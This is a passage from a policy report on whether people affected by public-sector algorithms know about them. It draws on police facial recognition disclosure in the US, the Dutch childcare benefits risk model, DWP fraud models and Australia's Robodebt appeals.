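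From Pew's figures alone, the gap in personal awareness could be anywhere from zero to 84 per cent. It would be zero if providers had used AI only on the 16 per cent who said yes, and 84 per cent if they had used it on every adult in the country. The hospital figures make the lower end of that range very hard to believe, but they are not enough to give the gap's exact size.

### People arrested after a face search

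The Washington Post got further with police use of facial recognition because its reporters started from cases in which officers had used the software. They spent six months requesting internal records from more than 100 American police departments that had publicly indicated they used facial recognition to identify suspects. More than 40 sent some data, and 30, in 15 states, sent incident reports and arrest warrants covering more than 1,000 cases from the previous four years.

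For each case, the reporters then searched court records for any public document that mentioned the software. Where they could find contact details, they also asked the defendants or their lawyers whether they had known about it. The vast majority said they had not.

Defendants often could not have learned from the police report that facial recognition had been used, because officers had described the identification in other terms. After a man beat up a stranger in Evansville, Indiana, police said they had recognised him by his tattooed arms, his long hair and earlier booking photographs. In Pflugerville, Texas, police said they had learned a shoplifting suspect's name "by utilization of investigative databases". Internal records showed that facial recognition had helped in both cases.

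The sample contains only departments that admitted to using the technology and handed over their files. These departments may be more open than the rest, and if so, people arrested elsewhere knew even less. Local law also makes a large difference. Police in Arvada, Colorado, sent documents showing that they had disclosed every use since a state law began requiring disclosure in 2022.

The newspaper's most precise figure comes from Miami, where police have kept detailed data on their searches since 2020. Over four years they ran 2,500 searches, in cases that produced at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. About one in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the software, which would be roughly 12 of the 186. The county's chief public defender did not know how many of his clients were on the list until The Post showed it to him.

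The Miami figure may be too low, because the reporters reached only some of the arrested people and their lawyers, and police may have told others in conversations that left no written record. The Miami police also said that officers had sometimes used the software for something other than identification, such as finding the social media accounts of a suspect they already knew. In some files the victim knew the suspect, although the data listed a positive identification by facial recognition. Telling those suspects would have mattered less. The police did not give the number of such cases, but even if they made up a third of the 186, and all 12 of the informed people were among the remaining 124, the share told would be under 10 per cent.

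The Miami count also leaves out people whom officers questioned after a match but did not arrest. These people count as affected because officials acted on the software's result, but they faced no charges and probably had no lawyer to look into how police found them. Nobody knows how many there were or what they were told.

### How the wrongly arrested found out

People may learn part-way through a case that a system was applied to them, as Quran Reid did. Reid, who spent six days in jail, was 28 and living in Atlanta when a sheriff's office in Louisiana sought him on suspicion of buying luxury purses with stolen cards. His lawyer learned about the face search and told him days after he was jailed. The lawyer then pointed out that Reid has a mole on his face and the person in the crime-scene image does not, and the case was dismissed. Reid has since sued the sheriff and the detective.

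The Washington Post linked facial recognition software to the wrongful arrests of at least seven innocent Americans. All seven cases were dismissed. Some of those arrested learned about the software during an interrogation, some from papers given to their lawyers, and others from an officer's remark. These cases don't show that innocent people usually find out, because reporters can link a wrongful arrest to the software only if somebody has discovered that police used it. By January 2025 the newspaper had counted eight such arrests. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) quotes its warning that these "are probably a small sample of the problem", because most police departments do not have to disclose their use of the technology.

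### Whether police now tell more people

After seeing the findings, Miami's police promised to train officers to mention facial recognition in every incident report, and said they would give prosecutors all their information on its use in past and future cases. Local prosecutors told police departments in the county to mention its use in public reports. But the prosecutors would not commit to reviewing all 186 arrests, so the promises did little for the people in those cases.

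No one appears to have repeated The Post's count since 2024, in Miami or anywhere else. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about rules. In the Miles case in June 2026, New Jersey's highest court required disclosure to defendants, but the ruling binds only that state. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. That ruling may make police more careful with a match, but it does not oblige them to tell the suspect about it.

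People do not learn that a system was applied to them just because an agency stops using it. Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases that involved it are still going through the courts, as Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice*. A defendant in one of those cases may know about the ban from the news and still not know that a search produced his name. More arrested people are probably told about such searches now than in 2024, at least in New Jersey and Miami, but nobody has shown this.

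### Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters because of small errors in their claims for childcare benefit, such as a missing signature, and often demanded all the money back. The scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, involved a risk model that helped choose whose claims officials checked.

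Staff at the authority's benefits service built the model in 2013 from past claims that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. It covered childcare benefit and rent benefit. The finance ministry explained how it worked in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before the service paid out, the model gave every pending decision a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring cases as they could handle that month. New applicants selected for a check could wait from one month to several for their first payment. Existing recipients kept getting the old amount, but the service held back any increase until the check was over.

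The service selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, from more than 80,000 people, according to its own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) (Results of the research into the consequences of manual handling). Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases.

The model selected 80,000 people, but the office that runs the compensation scheme recognised only about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal, a smaller overlap than many accounts suggest. The service had other ways of choosing people to check, and much of the harm came from the harsh rules that officials applied afterwards. A victim who blames the model may therefore wrongly believe that it selected them, and someone it did select may never have thought of themselves as part of the scandal.

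### What the parents were told

The service's study examined 600 childcare cases that the model had selected and found that in 448 of them officials had sent the parent a letter asking for documents. In 441 of those cases, the letter stated clearly which information the parent had to send. Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this finding. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who asked which information the authority considered wrong or missing and often got no answer. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes the information from the tax authority as extremely limited.

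A letter can list the papers a parent must send without saying what is wrong with her claim or why the service chose it. The study's reviewers worked for the service, although they had not handled cases from the model before and two outside professors checked the method. They did not count how many letters mentioned the model. Their 600 cases were not typical, because the study took equal numbers of cases with each outcome, such as a stopped or an increased benefit, and added a group of recognised victims.

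Amnesty concluded that parents were "kept unaware" that an algorithm had selected their application, and that they received neither their scores nor general information about the risk factors.

Parents also could not have worked it out from how officials treated them. The study compared the cases picked by the model with 600 childcare cases that the service had picked because the benefit was large. Parents in 499 of those 600 cases got a letter asking for documents, so their experience was much the same as that of parents picked by the model. In 152 of the model's cases, parents got no letter, and some of them may have noticed only a delay.

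In 233 of the 600 cases from the model, the official added a marker that sent every later application or change by the same parent to a manual check. A parent could therefore be checked repeatedly, first because of a score and then because of the marker, without being told about either. The marker also appeared in 186 of the comparison cases, so parents could not infer from repeated checks that a model had led to the first one.

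### When they could have learned of the model

| Date | What officials made public | What a selected parent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A parliamentary paper lists the model among measures against benefit fraud | That it existed |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority finds its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory | That nationality had counted |
| November 2021 | The finance ministry explains the scoring and releases more than 70 documents | How it chose cases |
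| April 2022 | The ministry reports that officials had checked about 79,000 people after selection between 2014 and 2019 | How many others there were |

Amnesty's claim that the authorities hid the model from the public for a long time is right for practical purposes, and the public knew little about it before 2020. As the entry for 2013 shows, the model's existence was on record in parliamentary papers from the start. But a parent with a delayed payment was unlikely to read those papers, and a mention there would not have told her how the model worked.

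Even the later disclosures gave parents system awareness rather than personal awareness. The ministry's April 2022 account, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), reports that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. A parent who fitted that description might suspect that the model had selected her, but the model did not select most people who fitted it. The 2024 study reviews the model's whole history and describes no message telling the 80,000 people individually that they were included.

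The two big parliamentary inquiries do not fill this gap. *Unprecedented injustice* left risk profiles that used nationality outside its remit. The Dutch House of Representatives' later inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to people and the law, 2024), examined them and concluded that the state had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. Its published English summary covers how the government used data but does not report how many parents knew that a model had scored them.

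### Not told is not the same as did not know

All of this is evidence about what the authority told people, and most of it comes from official documents. Amnesty used government papers, parliamentary debates, press reports and letters exchanged with the Dutch government. It did not ask a sample of selected parents what they had believed at the time. Its statement that they were kept unaware is a well-supported account of the authority's conduct, but it does not measure their awareness.

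People sometimes learn that a system was applied to them without being told. Parents were raising concerns about the fraud checks with the data protection authority as early as 2017, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights received several complaints from victims over the years. Some evidently suspected a systematic problem. Most parents probably blamed prejudiced officials or hostile rules rather than a score, which would not count as personal awareness, but a few may have guessed correctly or heard about the score from a lawyer or civil servant. People also sometimes remain unaware after being told. If the service had put a sentence about risk selection into its 448 letters, some parents would have missed it among the demands for documents.

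The difference is smaller in the police cases, because The Post asked defendants or their lawyers directly and most said they had not known. In welfare, probably almost none of the 80,000 knew that the model was being applied to them while it was running, since the authority didn't tell them and they couldn't have guessed it from how they were treated. This is an inference from one scandal in one country, and no better-documented welfare case seems to have emerged in 2025 or 2026. The British records on DWP's model have the same limitation, as they show what the department published and not what claimants took in.

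The Dutch evidence does not cover people who scored low. The model processed every pending decision on childcare and rent benefit each month, so it affected far more than 80,000 people. Because officials and inquiries have concentrated on those who were checked, nothing is known about whether most of the people affected knew the model had been applied to them.

The service could count the people it had selected, so a researcher with access to its records could survey a sample of them. But the answers would no longer show what parents knew when their payments stopped, because after years of news coverage, many people who had no idea in 2016 will sincerely remember having suspected an algorithm at the time.

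## Why people are not told

Dutch officials did not tell parents that a risk model had picked their claims, and Miami's police told only about one in 16 of the people they arrested after a face search that they had used one. People may be unaware for several reasons. The software may work out of sight, the agency may want to keep it secret, the supplier may insist on confidentiality, or the officials who deal with the person may not know about it themselves. The public may also understand too little about algorithms to take in what agencies do publish. The remedy depends on the cause. An agency that has never thought of mentioning its software may only need to add a sentence to a letter, while one that leaves the software out on purpose will resist adding it.

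### The person sees only a letter

Software that ranks or flags cases runs before anyone contacts the person concerned. Joan's score put her claim in an official's queue, but she received only the official's letter asking for information. Unlike a traveller whose passport an automatic gate rejects, she had no sign that a machine was involved.

British claimants often get very little explanation. In 2020 DWP set up a Risk Review Team, which has suspended payments on claims flagged as a high fraud risk. Stevens reports in *Risky business*, an article for welfare advisers, that 29 constituents had contacted one MP, Kate Osamor, about suspended Universal Credit payments. The longest suspension had lasted 11 months, and the constituents had been told little beyond a mention of suspected fraud.

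DWP also runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing claims are correct. Big Brother Watch expects them to cover more than two million people by the end of the decade. It says DWP uses automation to select people, then demands documents from them with minimal explanation. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. DWP publishes national progress figures for the reviews, citing openness and transparency as a reason in its *Targeted Case Review Management Information*, but claimants cannot look up why they were selected.

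One explanation for why nobody tells claimants about their scores is that agencies were bad at explaining decisions long before they used scores. *You reap what you code* (2023), from the British charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found that several design choices in Universal Credit's online system keep claimants from understanding decisions and their appeal rights. The problems it lists include inconsistent notification and inadequate reasons, which would affect claimants even if staff did every step by hand. Zajko likewise argues that opaque decisions and suspicion of claimants are much older than AI.

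The Dutch evidence fits this view. Parents whom the tax authority picked because their benefit was large got much the same letters as parents picked by the model. Officials told neither group why it had been chosen, so they were not hiding the model in particular. An agency that doesn't usually explain its selections will leave out an algorithm without anyone deciding to conceal it.

### The argument for secrecy

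Other agencies do decide to conceal it. The argument for secrecy about fraud software has four premises:

1. Fraudsters look for information about how agencies detect them.
2. Information about an algorithmic system would help them to avoid it.
3. The extra fraud would be greater than any fraud that publicity deterred.
4. The harm would outweigh what the public and affected people gain from knowing.

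DWP defended this position for nearly four years against Jake Hurfurt, head of research at Big Brother Watch. In April 2022 he asked for the data protection impact assessments of any profiling or machine learning in the department's anti-fraud unit. These assessments set out the risks of using people's data and how the organisation will reduce them. DWP refused, but later released redacted copies and, during a hearing in May 2024, more of the text. In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal against the remaining redactions.

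The public evidence that fraudsters study DWP's systems is thin. DWP cited two prosecutions. In one, seven people had claimed benefits with stolen identities. In the other, five people had used false documents to claim £53.9 million, resubmitting rejected claims until they went through. The First-tier Tribunal noted that nobody suggested in either case that the fraudsters knew how DWP processed data. A DWP witness said that criminals exchange information for use in fraud, but she did not know whether they had any non-public information about DWP's systems, because another team dealt with that. The tribunal also heard evidence in private, which may have been stronger, but outsiders cannot assess it.

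When the tribunal considered whether information would help fraudsters, it compared them to a thief, who will probably steal where there are no security cameras, and called this common sense. But shops put up signs to announce their cameras, and a thief gains most from knowing where the blind spots are. The analogy is therefore a much stronger argument for hiding some facts about a system than others.

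| What an agency could disclose | What a fraudster could do with it | Position for DWP's Advances model |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Expect checks, and perhaps try a different benefit | Public since 2022 |
| What data it uses | Prepare those details convincingly | Broad description only |
| How it weighs the data | Design a claim that scores low | Withheld |

Just knowing that a system exists can help a criminal. The tribunal accepted that criminals would be likely to avoid a benefit if they learned that DWP was watching it, or move to one that DWP seemed to be neglecting. This argument no longer applies to the Advances model, because DWP has now published a record of it.

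The argument is stronger for data, but DWP applies it very widely. DWP states in its record of the model that the inputs are characteristics of the claim and that the model was trained on the outcomes of past requests. It withholds the datasets, the amount of data and even the model's name and version number. A version number would be of little use to a fraudster filling in a form, but it might help a hacker, since a DWP witness pointed out that attackers can exploit known flaws in named software. Hurfurt accepted this as a reason to hide technical details from hackers, but it doesn't justify hiding from claimants which facts about them the model uses.

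The case for secrecy is strongest when an agency would have to reveal how a model weighs the facts. If fraudsters knew that a certain answer raised the score, they could stop giving it. Some facts, such as age, are hard for an individual to change, but a gang with a stock of stolen identities can choose which to use. Honest claimants would also learn most from the same information about why the department had picked them, so preventing fraud does conflict with informing claimants here.

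DWP also argued that harmless pieces of information become useful once criminals combine them. The tribunal agreed that this could happen, but found that DWP keeps no register of what it has released under freedom of information law, so the department is poorly placed to judge what a new release would add.

### How much secrecy protects

DWP's witnesses thought that publicity might deter individuals from fraud but would not deter organised groups, which adjust their methods as a business would. Nobody gave the tribunal a measurement of either effect. The department has moved away from publicising which kinds of fraud it focuses on.

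If every fraudster learned to beat the Advances model, DWP would lose the money the model saves directly and any it saves by deterring fraud. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's most senior civil servant told MPs that the direct saving was less than £5 million over three years. The model had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected. The saving comes to under £1.7 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the £0.8 billion that DWP paid in advances in 2024–25.

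The model could have deterred much more fraud than it caught. DWP says it helped to more than halve estimated fraud on advances, and its direct savings seem too small to explain that fall. Other controls probably account for much of it. But the model could deter only people who had heard of it or suspected it existed, so the larger its deterrent effect, the weaker the case for hiding its existence.

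The tribunal decided that the public interest favoured withholding the rest of the documents. It said that most of the redacted text did not deal with AI, bias or automated decisions, so publishing it would not greatly improve public understanding. But it criticised DWP, finding that the assessments explained risk poorly and that the privacy charter, which DWP relied on as a form of openness, could be confusing. The tribunal also had to judge the public interest as it stood in May 2022, before DWP published its record of the model.

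Hurfurt's case concerned the public release of detailed documents, and the tribunal did not decide whether DWP could tell a claimant that a model had scored her request. The arguments for secrecy apply poorly to that question. If the department told everyone who asked for an advance that software scores every request, each of them would gain personal awareness, and a fraudster would learn nothing about his own score. A notice sent only to people with high scores would be riskier, because a gang could keep changing its claims until the notices stopped. The five people who resubmitted their rejected claims worked in much the same way, though they learned enough from the rejections without a notice.

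A fraud department that scores everybody risks little by telling people they were scored, which gives them personal awareness. The argument for secrecy is stronger against influence awareness, because the agency would have to reveal who was flagged and what followed.

### What DWP discloses now

The legal charity Public Law Project believed that the annual accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) were the first confirmation that the department used machine learning against fraud. The charity's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* (2022) described a trial disclosed in the accounts. An MP later asked whether the department would publish details of the algorithms in the trials, and the minister replied that it had no plans to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*).

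Much of the later disclosure followed outside pressure. The charity used freedom of information law to get an 11-page internal analysis. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, though DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The department has since published a fairness assessment for 2024–25 and, in December 2025, its record of the model. The record's one measure of performance is that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

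Big Brother Watch says that DWP now withholds some information it used to release, and that it has treated even coding languages as too sensitive to publish. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures.

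According to DWP's record, the model sends high-risk requests for advances to an employee for review. The two statements are compatible if a request for an advance is not a "claim", or if the employee's check is not a "fraud investigation". But someone who read only the answer could easily conclude that DWP had no such model. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

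Official watchdogs have depended on outsiders too. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights of European citizens who settled in Britain before it left the European Union. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it learned from stakeholders and independent research of possible nationality discrimination in the processing of advances. It sought assurances from DWP and took no further action.

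Public bodies sometimes refuse requests because finding the information would cost too much, rather than because they fear fraud. In the First-tier Tribunal case *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), a man wanted to know how DWP decided the order in which it told people on older benefits to move to Universal Credit. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* reports that the tribunal found the department held more information on this, but that complying with the request would exceed the legal cost limit.

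### Police who leave facial recognition out

The Washington Post found that police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to each photo search result. Ryan Gallagher, the department's operations deputy chief, said that Florida's public disclosure laws exempt investigative techniques, and that the department would reveal the source of a lead if someone asked in a criminal case. That leaves it to defendants to ask, and they may not know there is anything to ask about.

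A few other departments said they treat a match only as a lead and never arrest anyone on a match alone, so the law does not require them to tell the suspect. In Pflugerville, Texas, a spokeswoman said detectives use many tools and databases, and that listing each one in a report is not protocol. Five departments defended non-disclosure. Most of those that sent records did not respond or declined to explain.

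None of these departments argued that criminals would learn to avoid the software. The Florida exemption may rest on that idea, but it would be a weak reason for not telling someone about the search after his arrest, when it is too late for him to cover his face. Other suspects would learn little from his case, since in Britain at least about 90 per cent of people already know that police use facial recognition.

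Pflugerville's explanation, a protocol of not listing tools, could account for a report that left out how officers got a name. It would not account for other reports The Post found, in which officers wrote that a witness or another officer had made the initial identification when software had made it.

Cassie Granos, an assistant public defender in Minnesota, suspects another motive. She told The Post that police probably want to avoid litigation over whether facial recognition is reliable. One of her colleagues had persuaded a judge to exclude a facial recognition result because the software was not consistently accurate. Her explanation is plausible, but none of the police documents that The Post published confirms it. Officers in Austin and San Francisco had a more obvious reason to stay quiet. Both cities banned police use of facial recognition, and disclosure would have revealed that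 officers got round the ban by covertly asking neighbouring forces for help.

### Officials who do not know

Sometimes the official handling a case could not tell the person about the software even if she wanted to. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They identified four algorithms in daily use, which helped determine such things as the stability of a foster placement and a child's risk of sex trafficking.

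The four tools had names like CANS and 7ei. A caseworker can use such a tool every day without thinking of it as an algorithm until somebody points it out. If a parent asked whether an algorithm had been involved, she might honestly say no. The problem is mostly that she doesn't connect the tool with the word "algorithm". She could describe it to the parent, and would give a better answer to a question that named it.

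In Miami, officials themselves did not always know when police had used facial recognition. The county's chief prosecutor, Katherine Fernandez Rundle, said that before The Post contacted her, police had not told her office about its use in the vast majority of cases. The chief public defender had not known which of his clients it had identified. Yet in January 2024 Miami's assistant police chief, Armando Aguilar, had told a congressional panel that his department was the first to be "completely transparent" about the technology. By July he acknowledged that officers may not always have informed prosecutors.

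American prosecutors must give defendants information that would help prove their innocence or damage a witness's credibility. Courts disagree about whether this rule covers AI identifications. Even a prosecutor who believes it does cannot hand over a search result she doesn't know about. Because one group of officials did not disclose the results, two other groups of officials, and then the defendants, did not learn of them.

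DWP creates official ignorance by design, because its safeguard against rubber-stamping keeps the reviewing employee from knowing that the model made the referral.

Front-line employees' lack of knowledge cannot explain why the organisation as a whole says nothing. Miami's police had records of their own searches. DWP's software has to separate the requests it refers from those it lets through, so the department could have it generate a standard message without telling the employee anything. In Coral Springs the officers did know, because they received the search result with an instruction not to document the search.

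### Purchased software and trade secrets

A public body that buys its software may have promised the supplier to keep parts of it confidential, or may never have received them. New York prosecutors gave this reason for refusing to give details to the man accused of stealing socks. Contracts can discourage disclosure in other ways. Clearview AI sells police a widely used face search, and its contracts with several departments state that results are not "permitted to be used as admissible evidence" in court or in any court filing. A detective who took that literally would leave the match out of the sworn statement he files to get an arrest warrant, so the suspect would read only about evidence the detective gathered afterwards.

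In Francisco Arteaga's case, for example, little of the missing information belonged to a supplier. His lawyers asked for the algorithm's error rate, the full list of possible matches and the qualifications of the person who chose him from that list. A supplier might have a claim to keep the error rate confidential, but the list came from a New York police search, and the analyst's qualifications have nothing to do with the software. A New Jersey appeals court ruled that he had a right to information about the technology, but the police still declined to provide it.

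Trade secrecy does not explain why DWP withholds most of the technical details of its Advances model, since DWP states in its record that no third party was involved. It also does not explain why police don't mention that they ran a search, because they could do so without revealing how the search works.

Suppliers may have a more indirect effect, by leaving public bodies unable to explain what they bought. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify the risks. A council or small police force might say nothing to avoid questions that only the supplier could answer. The committee also found that people are often unaware that AI is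 used in ways that affect them, but it did not measure how much of that is due to suppliers.

### Whether the public understands too little

Agencies may publish enough information, but people may lack the background to understand it. Some evidence supports this explanation, since people with degrees had heard more about police facial recognition than people without, and better-educated Americans were more likely to say a healthcare provider had used AI on them. If a lack of background were the main cause, schools and adult education would do more to close the gaps in awareness than letters from benefits offices.

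The British survey behind the 90 per cent figure gives a strong reason to doubt that. Only 18 per cent of its respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, so at least 72 per cent had heard of the police technology but not the welfare one. Because the same people answered both questions, their schooling and general understanding of algorithms cannot explain the difference.

The education explanation is hard to defend on the grounds that some technologies are easier to grasp than others. Robotic care assistants are as easy to picture as a camera matching a face, and easier than a probability of fraud, yet only 24 per cent of respondents had heard of them. Respondents also needed only to have heard of each technology, not to understand how it worked.

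News coverage and visibility are more likely explanations. Many of the people in England and Wales who knew of local facial recognition had learned of it from social media or police vans. In Pittsburgh, the news was the most common source, and the traffic light system was the best known. The software used in benefits offices is less visible. DWP's first confirmed use of machine learning against fraud appeared in a set of annual accounts.

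No one appears to have compared how often the British press covers each technology with how many people have heard of it, so the effect of news coverage on awareness remains an inference. That effect is also hard to separate from the effect of government openness, because journalists can report only what officials reveal or what somebody uncovers.

Personal awareness depends even less on education. If the Dutch model had held up a computer science professor's childcare benefit, she would have got the same letter as everyone else, or no letter. Her education might have helped her suspect a risk score sooner than most parents and ask about it, but only the agency could have confirmed it.

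### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Deliberate secrecy can be distinguished from other reasons people are not told when there is a written instruction or refusal. Examples are the message to officers in Coral Springs and DWP's argument before a tribunal for keeping its documents from the public. Trade secrecy can be ruled out for the Advances model because DWP had no outside supplier. It remains a possible reason for facial recognition, though it would explain missing technical details much better than a failure to tell people the technology is used.

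Officials' ignorance is hard to treat as a separate cause. In Miami, prosecutors did not know because police had not told them. At DWP, officials do not know because of a safeguard. In both places, somebody in the organisation had the information and could have passed it on.

The evidence only partly separates the effect of low public understanding from that of non-disclosure. The British survey shows that low understanding cannot explain why people know of one system and not another, but it may still explain why some people know more than others about the same system. To find out, researchers would need to compare people with different levels of education in two similar places, one where an agency had told everyone and one where it had told no one. If low understanding were the main obstacle, telling people would mostly help the well educated.

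Habit and secrecy are the hardest reasons to tell apart, especially in welfare. DWP's refusal to publish its documents is deliberate, but that does not prove anyone decided to leave the model out of claimants' letters. The staff who drafted the letters may never have considered mentioning it. Internal drafts might show whether the omission was deliberate, and so would the department's response to a proposal to add a sentence saying that software scores every request.

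## Whether people can challenge a decision without knowing about the algorithm

Campaigners and defence lawyers object to agencies' silence about software mainly because they think it leaves people unable to challenge decisions. To challenge one, they argue, a person must notice that it has harmed her, trace the harm to a cause, know of a remedy and use it. Someone who has never heard of the software can't trace a harm to it, so she gives up or complains about the wrong thing.

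The argument resembles a well-known account of how disputes begin in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), which divides the process into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means coming to see an experience as an injury. Blaming means holding a person or "social entity" at fault for the injury and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming means taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. The paper gives the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and for years took it for granted that they would end up short of breath. They could blame an employer or a manufacturer only once they began to see their breathlessness as a problem. Few injuries become disputes, and in most of the other cases no one ever complains to the party responsible.

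### Where ignorance gets in the way

Joan can easily name the harm, because her payment has stopped. She can also blame the benefits agency for it, since an agency is a social entity. She has to believe that the agency was wrong to stop her money and could put it right, and she can believe this whether an official, a fixed rule or a learned model picked out her claim. People can therefore sometimes blame someone for a harm without knowing about the software behind it.

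Not knowing about an algorithm does more damage when the harm is also hard to see. Suppose a hospital uses software to score patients' risk and choose who gets extra nursing visits after going home, and the software scores one man too low. He gets the ordinary care and never learns that other patients had visits. The first obstacle to a challenge is that he has not noticed a loss, rather than that he does not know about the software. Telling him that software scored him would help only if he also learned what a higher score would have brought.

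People can also blame themselves. The visa applicants on Reddit who wondered how large a bank balance to show were looking for faults in their own applications. Someone who thinks a refusal was her own fault has no grievance in Felstiner and colleagues' sense, even if the software was badly wrong about her.

Knowing that an algorithm was involved in a decision doesn't tell people how to challenge it either. Many of the respondents to the Dutch survey who had not complained about an unexplained decision did not know that they could, or did not know where or how.

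### Appealing the outcome

The main objection to the campaigners' argument is that people usually appeal against an outcome, not against the way an agency reached it. A tribunal that hears Joan's case will ask whether she qualifies for the benefit. If she produces the missing tenancy agreement, she should win, whatever her score was. The objection is weaker when being selected for review is itself the harm. If the software picks Joan every six months and she passes every time, she has nothing to appeal against.

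Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much appeals against outcomes can achieve. The government introduced it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then led the country's administrative tribunal, explains the method in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The welfare department took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over fortnights. If the result was higher than the income a person had declared, the department asked her to explain. If she didn't reply, or the department wasn't satisfied with her reply, it assumed she owed money and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". In most cases no official was involved.

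A hypothetical student earns A$13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work and claims benefits in the year's other 16, when he earns nothing. His benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, so he was entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. But averaging his income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, which makes him appear to owe A$175 for each of the 16 fortnights, or A$2,800. The fee brings the bill to A$3,080.

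The student can see that the bill is wrong without knowing about the averaging, because he knows he wasn't working. But he has to prove it, perhaps years later, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. If he knew what the department had done, he could explain the error in one sentence and would know which payslips to look for. Influence awareness would make his appeal easier, but he could appeal without it.

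Many people who appealed did well. Between 2016 and 2022 the first tier of the tribunal questioned the legal basis for using averaged income in 431 decisions, and accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114. It therefore went against the method in about 79 per cent of the decisions where it took a position on it.

In these cases, tribunal members worked out the legal issues. First-tier hearings were private, the applicant was the only party present, and the member led the inquiry. In March 2017 one member, Professor Terry Carney, asked the department questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered. He ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and that the method was unlawful. An applicant could arrive knowing only that a debt looked wrong and learn from the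 tribunal how the department had calculated it. In cases like these, people learn about the algorithm by challenging a decision, whereas the campaigners assume that awareness comes first.

### Why the appeals did not stop Robodebt

Public ignorance cannot explain why the scheme went on for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. People could also tell from the nickname "Robodebt" alone that a machine was involved.

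The number of appeals was small compared with the number of debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. That is over 900 for each of the roughly 545 tribunal decisions on averaging. This is not an appeal rate, because others may have appealed on different grounds or persuaded the department to drop a debt. Still, most people who received an unlawful debt evidently never had a tribunal examine it.

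The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, for privacy and historical reasons. It usually did publish the outcomes of second hearings, which a losing party could request, but the department never requested one after a ruling against averaging. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against doing so because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The department also did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to. Each new applicant had to argue the case from the beginning, and each tribunal member could decide without knowing what colleagues had decided.

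Many of the department's staff didn't know either. Its chief official, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, never heard about the adverse ones. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that she had not read the 2017 ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her point about volume is fair, but it is a weak excuse for missing hundreds of rulings on the same defect in one of the department's largest programmes.

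The scheme ended after one recipient, Deanna Amato, sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful. The government abandoned debts based only on averaging and terminated the scheme in June 2020. Her case achieved what 431 tribunal decisions had not, because it was public and the department could not treat it as one tribunal member's opinion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes another judge, who said in a 2021 class action decision that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

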